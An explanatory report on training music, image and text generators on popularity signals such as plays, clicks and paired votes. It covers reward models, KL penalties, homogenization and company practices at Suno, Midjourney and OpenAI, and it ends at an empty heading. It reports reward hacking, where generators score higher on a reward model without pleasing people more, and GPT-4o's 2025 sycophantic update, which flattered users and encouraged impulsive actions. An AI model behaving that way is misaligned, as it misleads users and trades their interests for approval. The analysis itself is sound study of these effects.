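# Popularity metrics as training targets in generative music, art and writing systems

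## How audience choices become a training signal

A popularity metric is any count or average of audience choices, such as plays, likes, upvotes, clicks or wins in side-by-side votes. Streaming services and online magazines have long used these metrics to rank finished works. Developers of music, image and writing generators now use them to train the generators themselves. The metrics are appealing because nobody can write a formula for a good song, but almost anyone can say which of two songs they prefer. The worry is that generators trained this way will produce works that resemble one another, and that the votes leave out something valuable.

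### What a generator learns before anyone votes

A generative model is a program that trains on a large collection of existing works and then produces new ones of the same kind. In the first stage of training, it learns to imitate those works. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote, and many music generators do the same with sound. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the example of MusicGen, an open music generator from 2023. A compression program turns each second of audio into 200 tokens, so a 30-second clip becomes a sequence of 6,000 for the model to predict. Diffusion models, common in both images and music, instead learn to predict random noise that has been added to a real work. To make something new, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step.

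Neither exercise involves anyone's taste. The model scores well by assigning high probability to works like those in its collection, including the dull ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an untuned version of the language model Llama 3.1. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. The result is plausible as web text, but nobody would want it as an answer.

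Preference training, the later stage, adjusts a generator to produce more of what people chose. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025) treats this as a change of goal, from matching the statistics of the training data to producing work that people judge to be good.

### What each signal records

Spotify counts a stream when a track plays for at least 30 seconds, according to its *How your streams are counted*, so a favourite song and a track left on in an empty room each add one to the count. Bots can also add to the count. In March 2026, Michael Smith of North Carolina pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud after bots had streamed his hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

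Marketing also affects play counts. Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels flag priority tracks for its recommender system, the software that decides which works each user sees or hears. A subscriber who sued in November 2025 called this "modern payola", alleging that labels buy visibility by accepting lower royalties (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*). Spotify replied that the feature doesn't buy plays and applies only to Radio, Autoplay and certain Mixes, according to a statement carried by Rolling Stone India. A judge then sent the case to arbitration and dismissed the class claims (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*). When flagging gets a track extra consideration, its play count reflects promotion as well as appeal, and a model trained on plays learns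 from both.

Clicks measure even less, only that a title, thumbnail or opening line looked worth a try. Search engine researchers have studied the flaws in click data for years. *Handling Position Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Hotels Search* (2020) lists three. People click items near the top, they click items with attractive summaries, and their choices depend on how good the neighbouring items are. Position has the strongest effect. One standard correction, covered in the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), weights each click by the inverse of the chance that the user looked at that slot. If people look at the fifth slot a fifth as often as the first, a click there counts five times as much. This correction fails for items that nobody saw. When a system displays only its top few items, everything below the cutoff has no chance of a click, and *Correcting for Selection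 Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) points out that methods for correcting position bias had assumed that every item had some chance.

Likes and upvotes are deliberate, so they come closer to a judgement than clicks do, but only some people bother to leave them. A story with 500 upvotes may have pleased 500 of its 600 readers or 500 of 50,000, and the count leaves out readers who gave up on the first page. Exposure distorts these counts as it does clicks, because people can't upvote a story they never saw.

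Side-by-side votes remove much of the exposure problem, because the same person is offered both outputs for the same request. Even clicks become more informative when outputs are paired. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites earlier search research in which clicks were a poor guide to absolute quality but revealed relative preferences in paired experiments. Each recorded choice is a preference pair, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and Lambert writes that the companies use the selections for preference training. The song generator Suno likewise returns two songs per request.

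Paired votes have biases of their own. People rating text tend to favour longer answers, certain formatting, strong openings and agreement with their own opinions. The results also depend on who votes. *TuneJury* (2026), an open scoring model for music, combines votes from crowdworkers and visitors to a live comparison site with ratings by professional musicians, and there is no strong reason to expect these groups to want the same thing. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.

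### From choices to a score

Suppose a listener asked for a lullaby, received songs A and B, and kept A. That tells a developer nothing about how good A is in absolute terms, and most songs the generator could make will never appear in any pair. The usual way to get from pairs to a general score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of contests. It gives each output a hidden score r and sets

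P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the exponential is exp(−1), about 0.37, and the probability of choosing A over B is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so no score by itself means that a song is good.

A reward model is a neural network that learns to produce these scores. It takes a request and an output and returns a single number. For each preference pair, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. The error is 0.31 if the chosen song scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this error. After training on enough pairs, the network can score songs that no one has heard.

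Image-scoring models vary a lot in how well they match people's choices. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, checked four of them against human choices between pictures, where random guessing would agree 50% of the time. The weakest, CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, agreed with people 60% of the time, and the strongest agreed 88% of the time.

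The formula also loses information because it assumes one shared ranking with some noise around it. If half of listeners love song A and hate song B, and the other half feel the reverse, the best fit gives the two songs equal scores, just as it would for two songs that nobody cares about. Real audiences do split. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each pair of answers to open-ended requests and found wide disagreement. Existing reward models also tracked human ratings less well on the answers that divided people.

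### From a score to a tuned generator

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Left alone, this would drag the generator towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a KL penalty, a term that holds the tuned model close to the model it started from:

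average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. It is zero when the tuned and original models are identical, and β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence. As Lambert explains, the penalty is heavy when the tuned model puts a lot of probability on outputs the original would hardly ever have produced. The penalty is much smaller when the model only narrows its range of outputs. A generator that drops half of its original output, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of only 0.69 (the natural logarithm of two).

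Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For each output in a pair, it takes the ratio of the output's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original model, and it trains the model to make this ratio higher for the chosen output than for the rejected one. The logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by a constant β, replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the assumption of a single ranking still applies. Diffusion models can't compute these probabilities directly, so developers instead use the difference in how well the model removes noise from the two works, as Modrzejewski and colleagues describe.

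Current song generators use both routes. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a fairly small set. The developers wrote four versions of a description with lyrics for each of about 500 prompts, and the model produced four songs for every version, about 8,000 in all. Music experts ranked each group of four songs, and the two furthest apart became a preference pair, giving about 2,000 pairs. These pairs record specialists' taste rather than popularity in the ordinary sense, but the training step would be the same with pairs from the general public. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate reward model for each aspect of quality. The developers applied DPO first, then a method that adjusts the generator directly along the reward model's gradient. They found the second method better for fine detail but also easier to "hack".

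### When the measure becomes the target

"Hacking" here is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It also happens in music without generative systems. According to Fortune (2023), Spotify complained that some uploaders were cutting rain, static and whale sounds into tracks of about 30 seconds and putting them in playlists, so that a person who left them on for hours generated a royalty every half-minute. Honest musicians face a milder version of the same pressure. In an article from the University of Zurich, the researcher Luis Aguiar argues that the 30-second rule for royalties puts songs with long intros at a disadvantage and so can affect how people compose.

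Over-optimization is the same problem during training. The reward score keeps rising after higher scores stop meaning that people like the output more. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its examples and fails on new ones. An over-optimized generator earns higher reward scores even on new requests, but the reward model is an imperfect measure of what people like. He reproduces an early experiment in which Bai and colleagues split preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned a language model against the first. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

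*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways fine-tuning can go wrong in image models. The pictures can lose their recognizable content or their variety. A user will notice lost content in a single picture but has to compare many outputs to notice lost variety.

### Measuring sameness

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of works. It can happen within one model's output, across models, or across a whole body of works. When a single model's output narrows to a few recurring types, it is called mode collapse.

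The most common measure is the average distance between outputs. Software turns each work into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar works get similar lists, and then averages the distance between every pair of lists. For example, two models might each write four songs for the same request. Two piano ballads, or two dance tracks, might be 0.1 apart, and a ballad and a dance track 0.5 apart.

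| What the models make | Average distance within each model | Average distance between the models | Average distance in the pool of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes two ballads and two dance tracks | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| One makes only ballads, the other only dance tracks | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Both make only ballads | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Between the first row and the second, each model collapses but the pool stays the same. A study of one generator therefore can't establish that culture as a whole is narrowing, and a stable pool can hide models that each produce only one kind of work. How the pool grows also matters. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews research in which each additional AI-written essay added less new variety to a collection than each additional human-written one.

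Distances also need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per request from each language model and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 would mean identical. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They paired answers that met the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Some of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since the original study's same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

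Schaeffer and colleagues also count ideas directly, using an "effective number" that accounts for how unevenly the ideas are spread. Two equally common ideas score 2, while two ideas split three to one score about 1.75. Among 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80% used a river, and the effective number was 6.2. It fell to 1.9 when they excluded answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. So whether a model looks varied can depend on the measure and on what counts as one work.

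None of these measures identifies a cause. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that language models' answers to two sets of open-ended prompts grew more alike over three years. Preference training spread during that period, but much else changed too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may converge because they share data sources or train on other models' output. To establish whether training on popularity changes what generators make, studies have to separate its effect from these other influences. If it does, a harder question is whether anything of value is lost or people are simply getting more of what they like.

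## What companies say about training on user choices

Suno trains on its users' choices between the two versions it makes of every song. The company says it uses "signals" about which version a user preferred to learn what people are likely to enjoy in a song, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). It didn't specify the signals. They might include liking one version, downloading it, playing it twice or deleting the other, and some of these are better evidence of a preference than others. Someone who plays the first version, finds it good enough and leaves has expressed no opinion of the second. If Suno counts that as a preference for the first, its data will still have the position bias that pairing should prevent.

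These choices helped shape v6, the family of models that Suno launched on 9 September 2026 to replace all its earlier ones. Jack Brody, the chief product officer, said that Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and "user data", but that the most important ingredient was his team's understanding of what users look for. Suno uses "user data" to mean preferences, not audio that users uploaded. Brody gave a similar account in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, adding that the company carried over what it had learned about preferences from earlier models.

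Suno may therefore still be using what it learned about users' taste from its old models. If it reuses a reward model trained on pairs of older songs, the scores will be most reliable for similar songs, and closer to guesswork for unfamiliar kinds until users have compared some examples. Suno may have collected new pairs to address this. Brody declined to explain how the v6 models work, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*.

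### How Suno uses the data

In *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from before the v6 launch, Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, said the company collects preference data and uses it to train its models by reinforcement learning. He sees this as a large part of Suno's advantage. He argues that language models have benchmarks, and that making a model bigger is an efficient way to improve its scores. Music, he says, has no benchmarks or right answers, so size helps less, and Suno's models are fairly small. He credits much of the progress to research and preference data, and says Suno couldn't have developed its training techniques without so much of that data.

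Shulman is wary of building musical knowledge into a model. He says a model built around the twelve tones of Western music would only produce those twelve, so Suno models the raw sound instead. Preference training can reintroduce some of that limit. If most users keep the version in ordinary tuning, reinforcement learning will make microtonal songs (those that use pitches between the usual twelve) less probable, even without a rule against them. Shulman reports that people do make microtonal music on Suno, as well as trap with a sitar. The model can evidently produce such styles when a user asks for them, but these examples don't show what it produces from a vague request.

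Shulman also says that Suno is very good at country and pop, and suggests that it may do better in more formulaic genres. In its weaker genres, he says, it makes a lot of bad music, but a patient user can find something amazing. He doesn't attribute the difference to preference data, and a formulaic genre would be easier to imitate even without voting, so his remarks don't show that voting has pulled the model towards pop.

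Most of the people casting these votes make songs themselves. According to Shulman, 90% of Suno's users create something on any given day, usually for fun and with no plan to take the song elsewhere. He mentions two songs he made with his five-year-old, which mean a great deal to him but which almost nobody else would want to hear. A parent choosing between two versions of such a song is judging something quite different from what a stranger hears on the radio. When Suno pools many such choices, the result is a popularity metric, but it measures how much people liked versions of their own ideas, and the winning song may never have been heard by anyone else. Frequent users also produce more pairs than occasional ones, and Suno hasn't said whether it corrects for that.

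### Winning votes and winning users

Suno uses votes to measure how much people prefer one model to another, and might find that a new one is "10 percent preferred or 15 percent preferred". Shulman says this figure won't necessarily be "all that correlated" with how much users love and use the model, or how much the product grows on its release.

He doesn't define the percentages. If 10% means a ten-point lead, the new model wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, so users would often prefer the old model's song. Uptake also depends on factors such as speed, price and editing tools, which must account for some of the gap between votes and growth.

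A more relevant weakness of side-by-side tests is that they can miss repetition across a model's songs. Suppose a model gives every ballad the same final chorus, and each ballad wins 55% of its votes. A voter who hears one song from each model can't detect the repetition, but a subscriber who makes thirty ballads in a month will notice it and may cancel. Shulman doesn't claim that this has happened at Suno, and his remark is only an executive's impression of past releases, without data to support it. Still, he was speaking about his own company's tests and had little to gain from playing them down.

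Brody regards retention (whether users keep coming back) as the only metric that really matters, according to a podcast summary from Products That Count. Retention could in principle reveal boredom that a single vote wouldn't. But Brody was talking about managing a product, and Suno hasn't said it trains on retention.

### Variety and personal taste as features

Suno markets one of its v6 models for its variety. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes the flagship as reliable, precise and consistently polished, and a second model, v6-wild, as "less predictable and more varied". Suno's help page, *What's new in v6?*, adds that v6-wild blends genres and gives results that go further from the prompt. Brody told Engadget that musicians and producers had said "time and time again" that they often want a brainstorming partner rather than the single best output.

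Suno thus comes close to admitting that the song most likely to win a vote can be the wrong one for a musician looking for ideas. This is much weaker evidence that preference training made the flagship predictable. Suno could have produced v6-wild with less preference training, a heavier KL penalty, different data, or more randomness when the model picks each next piece of sound. It hasn't said which, and its descriptions of both models are marketing copy unsupported by measurements of variety. Variety would also be hard to measure because a model can score well on average distance by straying from the prompt, for example by answering some requests for a lullaby with a polka.

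Only paying subscribers can use v6-wild, while free accounts get v6-mini, a faster and lighter model. Axios reports that more than 100 million people have used Suno and that it has more than 2 million paid subscribers. Most people who have tried Suno have therefore probably never had access to a model the company designed to be varied.

Suno also departed from a single shared taste with My Taste, which it launched in March 2026. According to Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026), the feature learns a user's usual genres, moods and references over time and applies them through a button called the Magic Wand. In the steps on Suno's help page, *My Taste*, the user types a few styles and clicks the wand, and Suno replaces the styles with a longer description that reflects the user's listening and creation habits. The feature is on by default, but users can view, edit or disable it. Suno's privacy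 policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Personalization Profile Creation*, allows the company to build personalization profiles from users' activity and content.

According to Suno, My Taste rewrites the user's request but doesn't change the model. Two people who both type "acoustic lullaby" might get different descriptions, one with brushed drums because that user plays a lot of jazz, the other with fingerpicked guitar. Songs could then vary more across users while each person's own songs grow more alike. The profile can also reinforce itself, since the jazz fan's next choices will be among songs that Suno has already made more like jazz. A user who never uses the wand should see neither effect.

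### Midjourney's ratings

Midjourney has been unusually direct about the source of its default style. When it introduced model personalization in June 2024, it said that every prompt leaves a lot unstated, and that its algorithms usually fill the gaps with the combined biases and preferences of its community. Personalization replaces these with the individual user's preferences, based on the images they like on the site and the favourites they pick from pairs. Midjourney said at the time that the feature needed about 200 of these choices to have an effect. With version 7, in April 2025, it turned personalization on by default, and users had to rate images to unlock it.

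Midjourney didn't explain how the community's preferences entered the default model. The obvious explanation is preference training on users' selections, which Lambert reports. But training images that already favoured popular styles would produce a similar default, and both could easily have contributed.

A model's defaults matter most when the prompt is short. A user who asks for "a castle" leaves the model to choose the light, palette, angle and style. If those choices come from one community average, many users will get similar castles. The average has much less effect when the user specifies all of these things. Personalization helps a user who writes short prompts only if their ratings differ from the community's.

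### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described how user ratings contributed to a failure. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version became markedly sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The next day, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

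A longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that OpenAI tunes its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and that the weight on each affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

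A modest change in the weights on two training signals can change which response scores higher. Suppose a user shares a weak poem. In this invented example, honest criticism scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while gushing praise scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Total for honest criticism | Total for gushing praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
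| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

At a weight of 0.5, the thumbs data narrows the gap, but training still favours criticism. At a weight of 1, training favours praise, although each signal's score for each reply is unchanged.

OpenAI's trial before release, like the reward, relied on users' approval, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval. The small group of users who received the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good evaluation and trial results, and later called that the wrong decision.

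It is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination. The company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI put a popularity metric into a widely used model's reward and came to regret the result, but the evidence that the metric caused the problem rests on the company's own diagnosis.

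### Whether music can lean harder on preferences

Sonya Huang, who interviewed Shulman for Sequoia Capital, suggested that Suno can use preference data "in a much stronger way" than developers of text models can, because a music company has less need to worry about sycophancy. Shulman replied, "A hundred percent."

This has some merit. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan can cost its user money, and enjoying the praise isn't evidence that the advice was sound. But giving pleasure is much of a song's purpose, so if a user prefers the version with the bigger chorus, it's hard to say what they have been misled about.

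GPT-4o's problem went beyond flattery. OpenAI concluded that it had optimized for how people respond in the moment at the expense of what serves them over time, and songs can fail in the same way. Listeners may tire of a hook they liked on first hearing, and a vote taken after one play can't capture that. Song generators can also hack their reward models, as WanSong's developers found. The reward model is just as inaccurate when the stakes are low, although its errors are more forgivable.

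Shulman's other remarks are hard to reconcile with his agreement. If a lead in preference tests doesn't reliably lead to more use, training harder on preferences could raise the measured lead without giving users more of what keeps them. He also says in the same interview that he and Huang won't agree on every song, which is a problem for any method that reduces their choices to one ranking. And v6-wild exists because some of Suno's customers aren't looking for the single best output. Suno can tolerate more mistakes than OpenAI because they do less harm, as Huang argues, but it doesn't follow that Suno can trust the preference data more.

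### What remains undisclosed

Suno's legal terms allow broader training on user data than its public statements describe. Its *Privacy Notice* (2024) lists the activity it logs, including playback, downloads, likes and comments, and reserves the right to train its models on "certain" of this information and on users' submissions. The wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Use Of Content To Train AI Models*, from June 2026, still covers activity and submissions and adds chat information. Suno's statement about v6 is narrower because it excludes uploaded audio, but it leaves unclear whether playing a song three times on Suno counts as a preference.

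Suno hasn't published other details relevant to homogenization: how many pairs it uses, how strong its KL penalty is (if it has one), and how varied its models' songs were before and after preference training. Without the figures on variety, nobody outside the company can tell how much preference training has narrowed its output, if at all.

None of Suno, Midjourney and OpenAI has said that it trains a generator on plays from Spotify or any other streaming service. Google's MusicRL experiment and a system for writing advertisements that Meta trained on clicks show that training on audience behaviour at scale is feasible. Suno's partners, which include Warner Music, presumably know how often people stream their recordings, but Brody says it's wrong to think of these partnerships as a way of acquiring training data. A developer could also use play counts before any preference training, by choosing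 the most-streamed recordings for a model to imitate.

A company with Suno's data may have little use for streaming plays as a reward. Promotion and playlists have much less influence on its users' choices between paired songs than on play counts. Play counts would also take longer to collect, and most new songs would have too few plays to be of much use in training. These are reasons to expect companies to favour their own users' choices, though some may also use plays.

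## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

None of these companies has published the strength of its KL penalty. A short formula gives the mix of outputs that a single round of training aims for. Depending on the penalty's strength, the same votes can produce a generator nearly as varied as before or one that makes almost nothing but its most popular style. Narrowing can therefore begin in one round, and repeated rounds of retraining could add to it.

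### From scores to shares

Suppose a song generator works in three styles, and a listener asks for a love song without naming one. The training target is the mix of styles with the highest average reward minus β times the divergence from the original mix. At the best mix, moving a little probability from one style to another can't raise this total. The move changes the average reward by the difference between the two styles' scores, and it changes the penalty by an amount that depends on how far each style already is from its original share. These changes cancel out only when

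r(x) − β × log(new share of x ÷ old share of x)

has the same value for every style x. Rearranging gives

new share of x = old share of x × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the shares add up to 100%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this is the only optimum.

| Style | Score | Original share | New share, β = 1 | New share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
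| Ballads | 1.0 | 40% | 48% | 89% |
| Dance tracks | 0.8 | 35% | 34% | 10.5% |
| Waltzes | 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 0.4% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores mean that a modest majority of listeners, 62%, would choose a ballad over a waltz. But a β of 0.1 multiplies every difference in score by ten before the exponential is taken, so the ratio of ballads to waltzes goes from 1.6 to 1 to about 240 to 1. The chance that two songs share a style rises from 35% to 80%. Listeners do benefit, as the average score rises from 0.81 to 0.98.

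The divergence at β = 0.1 is only 0.57, so a developer who reports a small divergence hasn't shown that variety survived.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the exponential is never zero and so every output keeps some probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that even an algorithm that works perfectly will end up with a narrow mix if the penalty is weak. The second reading is more useful for creative work, because at β = 0.05 only about one song in 36,000 would be a waltz, which no listener could tell from zero.

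GX-Chen and colleagues also note that two outputs with equal scores keep their original probability ratio at any β. If the original model wrote far fewer waltzes than ballads, waltzes could become as common as ballads only if listeners scored them higher.

Preference training can eliminate the less popular option even when the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that split voters 51% to 49%. Without a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original, the optimal model gives the more popular answer every time, even though the reward model has recorded the near-tie correctly. With a KL penalty of weight β, output shares match the votes only if β is 1 and the original model produced all the options equally often.

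The table assumes that all songs in a style get the same score, which is a large simplification. The formula applies to individual songs, and under a weak penalty a style's best songs matter more than its average. Suppose half the waltzes score 1.1 and the other half −0.1, keeping the average at 0.5. At β = 0.1, waltzes would then make up 43% of the output instead of 0.4%, nearly all from the higher-scoring half. A less popular style can therefore remain in the output if some of its songs score highly.

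### When listeners disagree

A reward model gives each song one score, even when listeners want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average share of voters who prefer it to each of the alternatives.

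Consider three styles and three groups of listeners:

| Share of listeners | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | C | B |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

C beats A with 60% of the votes and beats B with 65%, for an average of 62.5%. A averages 52.5% and B 35%. So C gets the highest score, although only a quarter of listeners like it best. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts C about 0.28 points above A and 0.76 above B. If the generator made the three styles equally often before training, about 94% of its songs would be in style C after training at β = 0.1.

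C is a reasonable choice for a radio station, which has to play the same song to everybody, because nobody ranks it last. A generator can make a different song for each listener, so it needs to compromise less. But variety alone wouldn't help these listeners much. If the generator picked styles at random in a 40/35/25 mix, people would hear their favourite 35% of the time and their last choice 37% of the time. They would benefit fully only if the generator could predict which style each listener preferred.

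Paired votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot omit the grant, which greatly harms the students who need it. A musical style that a few people adore and most mildly dislike would lose in the same way. They prove that no method can reliably recover average enjoyment from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average enjoyment if people's disagreements amount to the same kind of random noise for every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

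Borda counts are open to tactical voting too. If three in five of A's fans pretended to prefer B to C, A would come first with 52.5%, ahead of C on 50.5%. If all of them did it, B would win, so the tactic can backfire.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes and that every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared. For song generators, the pairs come from the generator's own output and include common styles more often than rare ones, so the fitted ranking can differ from the Borda count.

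### A preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the votes themselves favour familiar work. Typicality bias is the tendency of raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang and colleagues model the bias as a bonus for outputs that the original model already found probable:

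r(x) = true quality of x + α × log(original probability of x)

Putting this into the reweighting formula gives

new share of x ∝ (old share of x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality of x ÷ β)

Without the bias toward familiarity, three equally good styles with shares of 40%, 35% and 25% would keep those shares. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the exponent on the old shares is 5, and the shares become 62%, 32% and 6%. Familiarity acts as a tie-breaker, which matters in creative work because a request for a joke or a poem has many good answers.

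To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which an untuned language model assigned a higher probability was usually rated more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised the predicted chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four more preference datasets, the winning answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

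This is good evidence that raters' choices lean towards probable text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The four extra datasets did not control for quality, and in one of them GPT-4 made the choices. None of this work tested songs or pictures.

The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured α against the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β = 0.1, using α = 0.57 directly gives an exponent of 6.7. For a 200-token answer, adjusting for length gives 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. This is a much weaker effect, so the estimates support its direction but not a large loss of variety.

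Their own measurements also suggest other causes. In one family of language models, the variety of poems fell from 45% to 21% during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then to 11% after DPO. More than half of the loss came before any training on preference pairs.

### When higher scores stop helping

Narrowing can happen even when the reward model correctly predicts what people like, and errors in the reward model can also lead training to make each output worse. The classic measurements of this second effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human votes would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human voters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized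 language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's scores for their outputs.

The gold score rose at first, then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score gain = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score gain = d × (a − c × log d)

In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The constant a reflects how fast the answers improve early on, and c reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Past that point, the optimized model scores worse than the original. The curve was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted results for n up to 60,000.

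More data and larger reward models gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the model from drifting as far but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model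 began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it.

More recent work connects the safe amount of training to the number of votes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of quality among outputs, and p the chance that a given output suits the request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimization. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the vote-limited ceiling by only about 40%. In a niche genre p is small, so the same number of votes supports less training.

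Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the number of votes, M, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved. For their smallest reward models, log M alone fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns.

In all of these experiments a model stood in for the audience, and it judged answers individually, so the curves don't measure sameness.

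### Choices that change the outcome

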